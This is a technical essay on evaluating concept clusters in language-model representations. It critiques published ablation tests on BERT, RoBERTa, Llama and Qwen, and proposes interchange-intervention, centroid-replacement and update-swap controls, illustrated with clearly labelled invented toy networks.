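In the LACOAT study, Yu and colleagues subtracted a cluster's centroid from the last layer's [CLS] vector, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. The cluster was the one LACOAT had identified as most important for that prediction. For comparison, they also subtracted each of five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results. The table shows the results for RoBERTa.

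| Task | Accuracy, unaltered | Centroid subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Labels changed, centroid | Labels changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 96.1% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 91.9% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 82.1% | 88.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the cluster's vector is crucial to the model's decisions. The contrast with random vectors is striking, but the first two rows have another, less interesting explanation.

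The sentiment task has only two labels, so every changed label turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Accuracy fell by 40.4 points while 44.0% of the labels changed, so about 42.2% of all reviews went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. These are 44% of the answers that were originally right and 49% of those that were originally wrong. A classifier that ignored the text and gave every review the same label would produce nearly this pattern if both labels were about equally common.

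The geometry could easily cause near-chance accuracy. For sentiment, the most important token in the last layer is usually [CLS] itself, so $v$ is the centroid of the cluster to which $z$ belongs. If $z$ lies close to $v$, then $z - v$ is close to zero, and the output depends almost entirely on the output layer's constants, which favour the same label every time. Near-chance accuracy would then reflect the loss of the whole vector. The cosine between the vectors and their centroids would show how close they were, which can't be determined from the accuracies alone.

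A random vector of the same length as the centroid is a poor comparison for this case. In 768 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.04, so subtracting it shifts $z$ by only about 4% of the random vector's length along the direction that separates the labels. Subtracting a nearby centroid cancels most of $z$, including almost all of its component in that direction.

This comparison lacks two controls that would be more informative: the centroid of another cluster and the overall mean of the [CLS] vectors. In the invented example below, the three numbers in each vector represent sentiment, topic (positive for acting, negative for plot), and an offset that all vectors share. The review is a complaint about acting with the vector (−3.2, 2.1, 10), and the classifier uses only the first number.

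| Subtracted vector | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cluster, complaints about acting: (−3, 2, 10) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0) | almost undecided |
| Another cluster, complaints about plot: (−3, −2, 10) | (−0.2, 4.1, 0) | almost undecided |
| Overall mean: (0, 0, 10) | (−3.2, 2.1, 0) | clearly negative |

Both clusters pass the test equally well because both centroids contain negative sentiment, so the result would not show that the model relied on criticism of the acting. The same could well happen in RoBERTa's sentiment classifier, where 254 of the 400 clusters in the last layer are negative and 126 are positive. If subtracting any of the 254 negative centroids had the same effect on a negative review, the test would show only that the model uses sentiment, which was already known.

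In that layer, LACOAT's classifier puts only 71% of held-out vectors in the cluster that Ward's rule had chosen. For the remaining 29%, researchers could subtract the correct centroid from each vector, then repeat the test with the wrong one instead, and compare how often the output changes. If the rates are equal, it hardly matters to the prediction which cluster is removed.

The classifier still got 82.1% right on MNLI, which has three labels, and this is evidence against the idea that subtracting any large centroid ruins the vector. Yu and colleagues suspect that the information needed for MNLI is spread over several clusters, because the task requires reasoning across sentences. Their explanation fits the example above, in which subtracting a vector without sentiment doesn't change the prediction. But if the most important token in MNLI is often a word and not [CLS], the subtracted centroid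 may have been farther from $z$. Measuring the cosine would again distinguish the two explanations.

### Projection and the control with another direction

Garg and colleagues used projection to compare five methods on film reviews, toxic comments and news articles in four categories. They found the token that mattered most to each prediction, looked up its cluster in a layer below the last one (layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa), and removed the cluster's direction from that layer's sentence vector. The sentence vector was [CLS] in BERT and RoBERTa, and the average of all token vectors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. A small classifier, trained separately on the unaltered sentence vectors, then predicted the label.

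The table gives that classifier's accuracy. "Ward centroid" is their version of LACOAT, and "assigned prototype" is the vector that the cross-layer codebook assigned to the token. For the last column, an additional control, they removed five other prototypes per sentence that were used elsewhere in the data.

| Model and texts | Unaltered | Ward centroid removed | Assigned prototype removed | Another prototype removed |
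|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reviews | 87.8% | 62.7% | 5.9% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa, comments | 91.2% | 56.3% | 61.3% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8% | 38.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% |
| BERT, reviews | 82.5% | 77.6% | 53.1% | 77.6% |
| BERT, comments | 90.0% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 86.1% |
| BERT, news | 74.6% | 66.8% | 64.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama, reviews | 90.5% | 77.8% | 78.5% | not reported |
| Llama, comments | 84.3% | 77.9% | 79.3% | not reported |
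| Llama, news | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Qwen, reviews | 87.3% | 67.4% | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen, comments | 83.1% | 63.5% | 58.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen, news | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% |

Garg and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of greater faithfulness. By this measure, the cross-layer codebook came first in five of the 12 settings, Ward clustering in three, a codebook trained on a single layer in two, and two types of sparse autoencoder in one each.

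The control that removes another prototype is the most useful part of the study, because it tests whether removing any learned direction would do as much damage. In eight of nine settings, removing the assigned prototype did more damage. In the RoBERTa toxicity model, for example, removing the assigned prototype lowered accuracy by 30 points, while removing another lowered it by only two. For Ward's clusters, the corresponding test would remove the centroid of a different cluster.

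The damage is much more specific in some settings than in others. In four settings, removing another prototype caused only 8% to 24% of the drop caused by removing the assigned one. In the other five, it caused 32% to 130%. The average cosine between prototypes was below 0.6 in the first four settings and between 0.68 and 0.91 in the other five. When prototypes point in similar directions, removing one also removes part of the others. On RoBERTa's news articles, where the average cosine was 0.91, removing another prototype brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing.

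The choice of the other prototypes also makes the control easier to pass. Garg and colleagues sampled them at random, favouring those far from the assigned one, so many probably belong to texts with a different label. A stricter control would use the nearest prototype with the same label, because an explanation should distinguish between neighbouring clusters too.

Removing the ten most active features of a sparse autoencoder hardly affected Llama or Qwen. Garg and colleagues attribute this to autoencoders dividing one concept among many features, and note that it might be a general limitation of sparse representations in this kind of test. The shared offset could also contribute. Centroids and the sentence vectors in these two models are both averages of token vectors, so both contain whatever all tokens have in common. Removing a centroid therefore removes some of the shared offset, while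 removing a few autoencoder directions may leave it in place. Removing only the overall mean would measure how much of the damage comes from the offset.

### Accuracy far below chance

The most striking result in the table is the fall in accuracy from 87.8% to 5.9% on film reviews. The reviews have only two labels, so a classifier with no information about sentiment would get about half of them right. An accuracy of 5.9% means that the classifier systematically gives the wrong answer, so the ablation reversed the information about sentiment rather than removing it. Swapping the two labels in its predictions would give 94.1% accuracy, which is higher than with the unaltered vectors.

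Projection can do this when all vectors share a large offset. In another invented example, each vector's first number is sentiment, as before, and its second is the offset.

| Review | Sentence vector | Direction removed | Result | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | (−1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | positive |
| Positive | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | negative |
| Negative, but with a neutral sentence vector | (0, 3) | (−1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | positive |

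In the top row, the dot product is 1 + 3 = 4, mostly from the offset. The formula therefore removes two copies of (−1, 1), which takes away twice as much negative sentiment as the vector contained. In general, when both vectors have a positive offset, the prediction reverses whenever the ratio of sentiment to offset is larger in $v$ than in $z$. RoBERTa's prototypes for film reviews have an average cosine of 0.75, so they probably share a large offset.

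The bottom row may explain why the reversed verdicts are more accurate than the original ones. The sentence vector contains no sentiment, but the direction removed from it depends on an important word elsewhere in the review. Removing a "negative" direction from negative reviews and a "positive" one from positive reviews therefore encodes the label in the sentence vector with the opposite sign.

Other results from the same study fit this account. In layer 4 of RoBERTa's toxicity model, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 17.3%, and reversing every prediction would make it 82.7%. In layer 4 of the sentiment model, the ablation raised accuracy from 53.7% to 70.7%. Garg and colleagues suggest that the ablation may have removed noisy or redundant features. The choice of prototype could also have added information, since the sign depends on whether $z\cdot v$ is positive or negative.

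This can change the ranking of the methods. For RoBERTa on film reviews, removing the Ward centroid left accuracy at 62.7%, much closer to the 50% expected if sentiment had disappeared. The codebook is far more faithful than Ward clustering by the published measure, but Ward clustering did better at removing information.

Researchers could improve the test by training a fresh classifier on the altered vectors, which would recover the sentiment if it were still there. They could also remove the same direction from every sentence, whatever words it contains. This fixed projection cannot add information to a vector, so it rules out the effect in the bottom row. It could still reverse some predictions, so the fresh classifier is needed either way.

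### A separate classifier in place of the model

The classifier in these tests is separate from the language model. Garg and colleagues trained it on the sentence vectors and their labels, then applied it to the altered vectors without retraining. They used 20-fold cross-validation, so they never tested the classifier on sentences it was trained on. They also used the same classifier for every method, which keeps the comparison consistent. A fall in accuracy shows that the classifier relies on the removed direction, but the language model itself may not rely on it.

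In BERT and RoBERTa, the altered vector comes from layer 8, and layers 9 to 12 never process it. If they did, attention could bring sentiment back into [CLS] from the other words in the review, and the prediction might hardly change. But a small change in layer 8 can also grow in later layers, so the prediction might instead change a lot. Only running the rest of the model on the altered vector would show which happens.

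The gap is even wider for Llama and Qwen, because they predict the label as the next token after the prompt and don't use an average of all token vectors. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that such averages may contain different information from a classification token.

The separate classifier is also rather noisy. For RoBERTa on film reviews, its accuracy on unaltered vectors is 87.8% in the main results but 76.0% in a test of the codebook's sampling settings. This 11.8-point gap is larger than many of the differences between methods.

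### Whether ablation can rank partitions

In the VQLC study, Yu and colleagues removed the cluster's direction from the last-layer vector that determines the prediction and compared the model's own output before and after, so they didn't need the separate classifier. They report the average change in the model's confidence and count a larger change as better. The table gives the results for RoBERTa.

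| Method | Film reviews | Toxic comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward clustering | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.722 |
| K-means | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.718 |
| VQLC | 0.493 | 0.466 | 0.726 |
| A certain model becoming undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The methods differ by at most 0.017 on any dataset. The bottom row, which is calculated rather than published, shows the change if a model that is completely sure of its answer becomes equally confident in every label (0.5 for each of two labels, or 0.25 for each of four). All nine measured values are close to those in this row. The obvious explanation, as in the LACOAT test, is that the vector lies near its centroid, so removing the centroid's direction leaves the output layer with little to distinguish the labels. When all three methods have this effect, the test can barely distinguish between them.

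On news articles, removing the direction changed 83% to 88% of RoBERTa's labels. Labels unrelated to the original ones would differ from them in about 75% of cases, so the altered vectors must still contain some information that steers the output away from the original label.

BERT's results are similar except for k-means on news, where removing the direction changed confidence by only 0.504, compared with 0.748 for Ward clustering and 0.749 for VQLC. The test can therefore detect a method that does much worse than the others. But this one result accounts for most of the gap between k-means and VQLC in the average scores across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, which are 0.339 for VQLC, 0.333 for Ward clustering and 0.308 for k-means.

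Changing VQLC's settings affects the score as much as changing the method does. For RoBERTa on news articles, the score was 0.720 with 200 prototypes, 0.729 with 400 and 0.712 with 800. Starting from random prototypes instead of widely spaced ones lowered RoBERTa's score from 0.726 to 0.713 but raised Qwen's from 0.195 to 0.226 on the same articles.

The cross-layer codebook has the same problem. Garg and colleagues varied the number of prototypes from 50 to 1,200 for RoBERTa on film reviews, and accuracy after ablation stayed between 6% and 12%. They list this limited sensitivity as a weakness of their evaluation, and suggest that different sampling settings produce different concepts that matter about equally to the model. But 50 broad groups and 1,200 narrow ones would give a reader very different explanations of the same review. If both pass equally well, the test probably measures something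 they share, such as sentiment.

The methods differ more clearly in how many labels change. For RoBERTa on film reviews, removing a cluster changed 35% of labels with Ward clustering, 46% with VQLC and 48% with k-means. On toxic comments, Ward clustering changed the most labels, while k-means changed confidence the most. These larger differences may not mean much, because tiny remainders determine the label when the output is nearly undecided.

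Llama and Qwen look more promising because their scores are well below the ceiling. VQLC had the largest change in confidence in five of the six settings. On toxic comments in Llama, it scored 0.123, compared with 0.080 for Ward clustering and 0.050 for k-means. VQLC may have found better clusters, or its vector may point more towards the shared offset. Removing the overall mean, or the centroid of a different cluster, would help distinguish these explanations.

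VQLC's vector is an average of encoder outputs, but Yu and colleagues remove it from the language model's original vector. They designed the encoder to keep its outputs close to the original space, but a direction may still not mean the same thing before and after encoding. Averaging the original vectors of the cluster's members would avoid this problem, and Yu and colleagues did that for the sparse autoencoders in a separate comparison.

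That comparison also illustrates how much depends on the method of removal. The scores are for toxic comments in Qwen3.5-2B.

| What the researchers removed | Change in confidence |
|---|---|
| VQLC cluster direction | 0.304 |
| Average vector of tokens with the same strongest feature | 0.093 |
| Average vector of tokens with the same five strongest features | 0.183 |
| The strongest feature itself, set to zero | 0.103 |
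| The five strongest features themselves, set to zero | 0.327 |

VQLC is well ahead of both average vectors but slightly behind the last row, although the same autoencoder produced all four feature scores. A fair ranking would compare interventions that remove the same amount of the vector, since larger interventions probably change the output more.

Even a perfectly matched test would use only one direction per cluster. It can't detect which items belong to the cluster or where its boundary lies. Suppose one partition divides negative reviews by topic and another divides them by length. If all the centroids point towards negative sentiment, the two partitions get nearly the same score despite offering different explanations. To compare them, researchers should remove only what distinguishes a cluster from others with the same label:

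$$d = v - \bar{v}_{\text{label}}$$

where $\bar{v}_{\text{label}}$ is the average of all vectors with that label. If removing $d$ has no effect on the output, the detail that the partition adds to the label plays no part in the verdict.

### Vectors that the model never produces

An ablated vector may be unlike anything the model encounters when it processes text. Layer normalisation gives the real vectors in BERT and RoBERTa a similar spread of values. Projection shortens the vector to

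$$\lVert z_{\text{proj}} \rVert = \lVert z \rVert \sqrt{1-\cos^2(z,v)}$$

When the cosine between $z$ and $v$ is 0.9, 44% of the length remains, and at 0.99 only 14% remains. The output layer was not trained on such short vectors. The label may therefore change because the vector is unusual, and the change may have little to do with the missing cluster. The MNLI result suggests that the output layer can handle some unusual vectors, but it doesn't show how many or how unusual they can be.

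Replacing the cluster is safer than removing it. If $u$ is the centroid of another cluster, the altered vector is

$$z_{\text{swap}} = z - v + u$$

Swapping one cluster's centroid for another's keeps the shared offset and the individual features of the text, and changes only what distinguishes the two clusters. For the complaint about acting, (−3.2, 2.1, 10), a swap to complaints about plot gives (−3.2, −1.9, 10), which looks like an ordinary vector. The verdict stays just as negative, so the model evidently doesn't depend on whether the complaint is about acting or plot. A swap to praise for acting, whose centroid is (3, 2, 10), gives (2.8, 2.1, 10) and a positive verdict. Together, the two swaps separate the effect of topic from the effect of sentiment, which removing the centroid could not do.

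A swapped vector can still be unnatural if the clusters have different shapes. Researchers can check for this by measuring the distance from the swapped vector to the nearest real vector from the same layer. If that distance is much larger than the usual distance between real neighbours, the test isn't reliable for that input.

### A minimum set of controls

When the test is in the last layer, most of these controls take little compute because they need at most another pass through the output layer. The fresh classifier takes more because researchers have to train it. When the test is in a lower layer, the layers above it also have to run again.

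| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Report the cosine between $z$ and $v$ and the length that remains | mistaking the loss of the whole vector for the loss of one cluster |
| Remove the overall mean on its own | effects of the offset that all vectors share |
| Remove the centroid of the nearest cluster with the same label | mistaking the effect of the label for that of the cluster |
| Swap in the centroids of other clusters, some with the same label and some with another | reactions to vectors that the model never produces |
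| Run the model's own remaining layers and output layer | measuring what a separate classifier uses |
| List which labels changed into which, and compare accuracy with chance | mistaking reversed verdicts for lost information |
| Train a fresh classifier on the altered vectors | claiming that the ablation removed information that is still there |
| Remove one fixed direction from every input | writing the label into the vector through the choice of cluster |
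| When ranking partitions, include one with a single cluster per label | crediting a partition for detail that makes no difference |

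## Checking an inherited cluster against the computation between layers

When 30 of the 40 tokens in a card cluster at layer 8 are together again at layer 9, the residual stream alone could explain the overlap, whether or not layer 9 used the cluster. The overlap therefore doesn't establish that one cluster became the other. Removing the cluster's centroid at one layer doesn't establish it either, because the claim is about what happens between two layers. To test the claim, a researcher has to change the earlier vectors, run the model's own layers on them, and check whether the later clusters change as the claim predicts.

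### What the claim requires

Let $c_\ell(i)$ be the cluster of token $i$ in the lower layer and $c_m(i)$ its cluster in the upper one. If the clusters describe the computation, a fixed rule $g$ should give the later cluster from the earlier clusters of the word and its context:

$$c_m(i) = g\big(c_\ell(i),\; c_\ell(\text{context of } i)\big)$$

The rule has to include the context because attention mixes information between words. In "not tedious", for example, the cluster of "not" should affect which cluster "tedious" falls into at the later layer. With 1,000 clusters and 20 words in a sentence, there are too many combinations to write out the whole rule. A researcher can instead test a simple version, such as "card terms stay card terms in any context", or train a small program to predict the later cluster from the earlier cluster numbers.

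The rule must hold both on ordinary text and after the researcher replaces some of the earlier vectors. The second condition is much stricter, as three invented networks show. Each network classifies film reviews using vectors of two numbers. The first number is the word's tone, and the second is zero until the layer under study adds to it. The vectors entering the layer are (−3, 0) for "dull", (−1, 0) for "tedious", (1, 0) for "charming" and (3, 0) for "superb". K-means with K = 2 gives a criticism cluster and a praise cluster. In this sample, every review with a critical word also contains "unfortunately", and every review with an approving word contains "fortunately".

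| Network | What the layer adds | "tedious" afterwards | Centroids afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | nothing | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) and (2, 0) |
| Word-based | (0, −4) if the word's own tone is negative, (0, 4) if it is positive | (−1, −4) | (−2, −4) and (2, 4) |
| Context-based | (0, −4) if the review contains "unfortunately", (0, 4) if it contains "fortunately" | (−1, −4) | (−2, −4) and (2, 4) |

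In all three networks, the same words share a cluster before and after the layer, so the adjusted Rand index is 1, even though only the word-based layer uses the difference between criticism and praise.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a system correctly captures the causes in a more detailed one. It relies on interventions, in which a researcher sets an internal value and recomputes everything that depends on it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example. For one input, a network has a hidden value of −0.34 and an output of −1.2, which stands for "false". Fixing the hidden value at 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which stands for "true".

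*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result of an interchange intervention as the model's output for a base input when chosen internal values are set to what they would be for a source input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, where the hypothesis is that one location inside the network holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the contents of that location with what it held for 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network didn't use the location, the output would still be 6. One correct result could be luck, so the hypothesis has to predict the output for every pair of inputs.

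Probing can't replace this test, because a probe can find information that has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues built a network in which this happens by design. They also applied interchange interventions to a BERT model trained on a difficult test of logical inference, where it answered 88% of the questions correctly. They found that the model partly followed the logical steps that had produced the correct labels. They found no sign of those steps in an older type of network, which answered only 46% correctly.

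*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general version of the theory and breaks one kind of simplification into three operations: leaving variables out, treating several variables as one, and treating several values of a variable as one. Clustering seems to involve all three. It leaves out the steps between the layers, treats the 768 numbers of a BERT vector as one variable, and treats every vector in a cluster as the same value. Merging values is the risky operation, because it is legitimate only if all vectors in a cluster have the same effect on the later clusters.

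Real networks rarely match a simple description perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy to measure how closely the two match. For clusters, this could be the share of swaps after which a token is in the later-layer cluster that the rule predicts.

Dalvi and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Garg and colleagues report no interchange interventions on their Ward clusters. The three tests below are therefore proposals, and how well such clusters would do on them is an open question.

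### Swapping a word for another member of its cluster

The swap test checks whether the members of a cluster are interchangeable:

1. Choose a token, and record its vector $x$ in the lower layer and its cluster in the upper layer.
2. Choose a donor from another sentence, a vector $y$ that belongs to a different word in the same lower cluster.
3. Choose a control, a vector $z$ from another cluster that is about as far from $x$ as $y$ is.
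4. Put $y$ in place of $x$, leave the vectors of the other words unchanged, and run the model's own layers. Record the token's later cluster, the update that the layers added to it, and the model's final output.
5. Repeat the run with $z$, and then repeat the whole procedure for many tokens.

The control has to be equally distant because larger changes usually have larger effects, and vectors outside a cluster tend to be farther away than those inside. If a cluster is well separated from all others, every outside vector is farther away than every member, so no such control exists and the test can't distinguish the effect of the cluster from that of distance.

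| Later cluster after the inside swap | After the outside swap | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | changes | the cluster's boundary matters for where the token ends up |
| stays the same | stays the same | the context decides, or the change was too small to matter |
| changes | changes just as often | the boundary means nothing to these layers |
| changes | stays the same | the layers use a difference that the clustering missed |

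In the film-review networks, "dull" and "charming" are both at a distance of 2 from "tedious", so they can serve as donor and control.

| Network | "dull" swapped in | "charming" swapped in | What the layer adds when "charming" replaces "tedious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | (−3, 0), criticism | (1, 0), praise | nothing, as before |
| Word-based | (−3, −4), criticism | (1, 4), praise | (0, 4) instead of (0, −4) |
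| Context-based | (−3, −4), criticism | (1, −4), criticism | (0, −4), as before |

The test reveals the context-based network, which was indistinguishable from the word-based one on ordinary text. Although "charming" is a word of praise, the review still contains "unfortunately", so the result is at a distance of 3 from the criticism centroid and about 8 from the praise centroid.

The copying network passes, even though its layer does nothing. The residual stream carries the donor's vector to the upper layer, where it falls in the donor's cluster. A change of cluster after an outside swap is therefore weak evidence in any model with a residual stream. The update is more informative because it stays the same in the copying network but reverses in the word-based network.

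The classifier that assigns the altered vectors to clusters makes mistakes, especially in BERT's upper layers, and these mistakes can also look like effects of the swap. So researchers should compare each result with the cluster the classifier assigns to the same token without the swap, rather than the one Ward's rule originally gave it. They should also report how far the token moved between the later centroids, because even a tiny movement can cross a cluster boundary.

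### Whether context makes the swap unfair

A contextual vector contains information about its sentence, so it may clash with the surrounding words after a swap. Suppose "dull" in "The lectures were dull" shares a cluster with "tedious" in "A tedious film with fine costumes". The vector for "dull" also contains information about the lectures and about its position at the end of the sentence. If the later cluster changes after the swap, that information may be the cause.

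This objection partly supports the point it is raised against. In the addition example, the replacement value also comes from a different input, and the swap is fair because the hypothesis is that the location holds only the sum of the first two numbers. If the location also held the third number and the network used it, the output would be wrong and we would be right to reject the hypothesis. Someone who explains a step by a cluster similarly claims that the rest of the vector makes no difference to that step. If traces of the old sentence change the result, the cluster leaves out something that the layers use.

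The objection is stronger when it concerns the comparison between donor and control. Members of a cluster often have the same grammatical role or similar positions, so a control from another cluster may clash more with the new sentence. The swap test would then give the cluster credit for an effect of grammar. Several repairs are possible:

- **Matching.** The donor and the control should have the same part of speech and similar positions in sentences of similar length. This is cheap, but other differences between their sentences remain.
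- **A sham swap.** The researcher also swaps in the same word from another sentence, choosing an occurrence in the same cluster. For "tedious", this would be another "tedious". Any effect comes from the change of context, so it gives a baseline for the other swaps.
- **Donors made in place.** The researcher edits the text to "A dull film with fine costumes", runs the model on it, and takes the vector for "dull" from that run. The donor then fits the sentence, though the researcher has to check that it still belongs to the intended cluster.
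- **Partial swaps.** Geiger and colleagues describe distributed interchange interventions, which translate a vector into new coordinates, exchange only some of them, and translate the result back. A researcher could exchange just the directions that separate the clusters and leave most traces of the sentence alone.

Donors made in place are probably the best choice where the edited sentence makes sense, with a sham swap as the baseline. Partial swaps are more flexible, but this means a search through many directions may find one that produces the predicted change for almost any grouping of words. Running the same search on a random partition, and testing the chosen directions on new sentences, would show how much of the success comes from the search.

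Feeding each word to the model alone would avoid all clashes, but it would also remove the effect of context, which the clusters are meant to capture. For example, "trump" could no longer be assigned to a card cluster based on the sentence around it.

### Replacing vectors with centroids

The swap test changes one word at a time, and the unchanged vectors of its neighbours may make up for what the swap removed. The centroid test checks the claim across the whole text at once. The researcher replaces every vector in the lower layer with the centroid of its cluster, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the loss increases. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it is low when that probability is high.

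An increase is hard to judge without knowing how bad the loss could get. A useful reference point is the loss when every vector is replaced with the overall mean, which contains no information about individual words. The share of the model's performance that the clusters preserve is then

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{centroids}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The table gives invented results for a classifier with a loss of 0.10 on unaltered vectors and 0.70 when the mean replaces them all.

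| Replacement for each vector | Loss | R |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid of its cluster | 0.25 | 75% |
| Centroid of a random group of the same size | 0.68 | 3% |
| Average vector of the same word in all sentences | 0.22 | 80% |

The random groups show how much performance any partition with these cluster sizes would preserve. This should be very little, because the average of 200 random vectors is close to the overall mean. The word averages are a harder comparison, and here they preserve slightly more performance than the clusters, so the clusters may be keeping little beyond word identity. Clusters that separate the senses of a word should do better than word averages on sentences where the sense matters, such as those with "trump".

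R usually rises with K, since giving every vector its own cluster would preserve everything. Researchers should therefore plot R for several values of K and compare methods only at the same K. The plot could also help them choose K, because it shows how many clusters the later layers need.

The film-review networks show why the test has to include the context. Suppose the probability of a negative verdict is $1/(1+e^{s})$, where $s$ is the second number of the word's vector. In the word-based network, replacing "tedious" with the criticism centroid leaves $s$ at −4 and the loss at 0.02. In the context-based network, that replacement alone also leaves $s$ unchanged. But "unfortunately" and "fortunately", whose difference determines the verdict in that network, could easily share a cluster of sentence adverbs. If their centroid lies halfway between them and the layer then adds nothing, $s$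 becomes 0, the probability of a negative verdict becomes 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.69.

A small increase in loss can also be misleading. In the copying network, the later layers would have to take the verdict from the first number. Replacing "tedious" (−1) with the centroid (−2) makes the negative verdict more certain, so the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13. Replacing "dull" (−3) with the same centroid raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.13. These changes partly cancel out in the average, which is a reason to measure the change from the model's original output as well as the loss on the correct answer.

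The existing BERT clusters would need some changes before anyone could run this test on them:

- Dalvi and colleagues clustered only about 210,000 of the roughly 5 million tokens in their sentences, so most tokens have no cluster. Leaving the vectors of those tokens intact would let information about the sentence bypass the centroids. K-means can handle the full set of tokens.
- The clusters contain averages over word pieces, but the model processes each piece separately. The researcher should cluster the pieces, or test only words that consist of a single piece.
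- In a fine-tuned classifier, the [CLS] vector may already hold the verdict. Its centroid would then preserve the verdict whatever happened to the words. Starting below the layer where clusters begin to follow the label reduces this problem, and replacing [CLS] with its overall mean forces the information to come from the words.

A centroid is also usually a vector the model never produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions with values that arise in the model. Swaps meet this condition for the vector itself, but centroids usually do not. An easy check is to repeat the test with the real member closest to each centroid. If the loss is much lower with these members, part of the damage came from using centroids the model doesn't produce.

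### Removing the updates in between

Neither replacing vectors nor averaging them separates a cluster that the layers build from one that the residual stream carries. For this, the researcher has to alter the updates themselves. In a model that adds its updates without rescaling the sum, the later vector is

$$h_m = h_\ell + u, \qquad u = \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{m} \Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the update from layer $j$. The update test has four steps:

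1. Choose a token whose cluster persists from layer $\ell$ to layer $m$.
2. Replace its total update $u$ with the average update over all tokens, and find the nearest cluster in layer $m$.
3. Replace $u$ instead with the update of a token from the same later cluster.
4. Replace $u$ with the update of a token from a different later cluster.

In step 2, the average is a better replacement for the token's update than zero. If the layers add (5, 0) to every vector, removing that shift moves the token away from all the later centroids, even though the shift is unrelated to its cluster. Step 3 is the control, which shows how often a token changes cluster merely because it received another token's update.

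| After the average update | After an update from a different cluster | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| cluster kept | cluster kept | carried by the residual stream |
| cluster kept | cluster lost | carried, but the layers also add information specific to the cluster |
| cluster lost | cluster lost | built or restored by the layers |

In the film-review networks, the average update over equal numbers of critical and approving words is (0, 0). With this update, "tedious" returns to (−1, 0), which is closer to the criticism centroid in every network. Judging by the cluster label alone, all three networks seem only to carry the cluster forward. When "tedious" gets the update from "charming" instead, it stays at (−1, 0) in the copying network but moves to (−1, 4), in the praise cluster, in the other two. The layers in those two networks evidently add information that matches the cluster.

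The update test does not show where the layers got that information. It gives the same result for the word-based and the context-based network, which only the swap test distinguished, so both tests are needed. If the cluster remains after a foreign update is swapped in, and the layers' updates don't depend on cluster membership, there is no evidence that these layers use the cluster.

The model can still use a carried cluster. The copying network passes the tone of "tedious" unchanged to later layers, which use it for the verdict. A researcher who finds that a cluster is carried from layer 8 to layer 9 should repeat the tests on higher layers before concluding that the model does not use it.

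In BERT, the test takes more work because the model normalises the sum after every addition. Subtracting the total update at the end would give a vector that the layers could not have produced, so the researcher has to replace the update inside each layer, let the normalisation run, and then continue the forward pass. Replacing only the attention part or only the feed-forward part would also help locate the step that builds the cluster.

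When several layers lie between the two partitions, the later layers' response to the change can affect the result. Swapping the total update, as above, holds their contributions fixed. Replacing the updates one layer at a time lets the remaining layers respond to the changed vectors, and they may restore a cluster that the first replacement removed. Comparing the two results would show how much of the cluster the later layers can rebuild.

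### A codebook that predicts the higher layer

The cross-layer codebook of Garg and colleagues, which they call CLVQ-VAE, comes closest to the rule $g$ for word vectors. It takes the vectors of a text from a lower layer, represents each by a prototype, and predicts the vectors in a higher layer. The encoder first computes

$$z = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\text{LN}(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 0.5$$

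where $x$ is the original vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and LN is layer normalisation. The limit on $\alpha$ means that at least half of the mixture is the original vector. During training, the method picks one of the five prototypes nearest to $z$ at random, with nearer ones more likely. This keeps more of the prototypes in use.

The decoder is a small transformer with six layers. It receives the prototypes for the whole text, so it can combine a word's prototype with those of its context, as the rule requires. But it also receives each word's original $z$, before a prototype replaces it. The decoder could therefore predict the higher layer well even if the prototypes contained nothing useful. Garg and colleagues include this second input so that the prototypes don't have to carry low-level detail and can represent broader concepts. That may well produce better word lists, but it means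 that a good prediction of the higher layer is not evidence that the clusters are sufficient.

They also trained a version without the second input, which is much closer to what the rule demands. They compared the two versions in nine combinations of model and texts, using ablation and the similarity between prototypes. Removing the full version's prototypes did more damage in seven of the nine, and its prototypes were more distinct in eight. On film reviews in BERT, for example, removing the prototype's direction reduced accuracy to 53% with the full version, but only to 76% with the prototypes-only one. Neither measure shows how accurately the prototypes alone predict the higher layer.

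That accuracy would be easy to report, since training already computes the error. It would be useful to compare it with the accuracy of the full version, of a version with prototypes shuffled between words, and of a prediction that copies the lower vector. The copying baseline matters because much of the information in layer 12 may already be present in layer 8.

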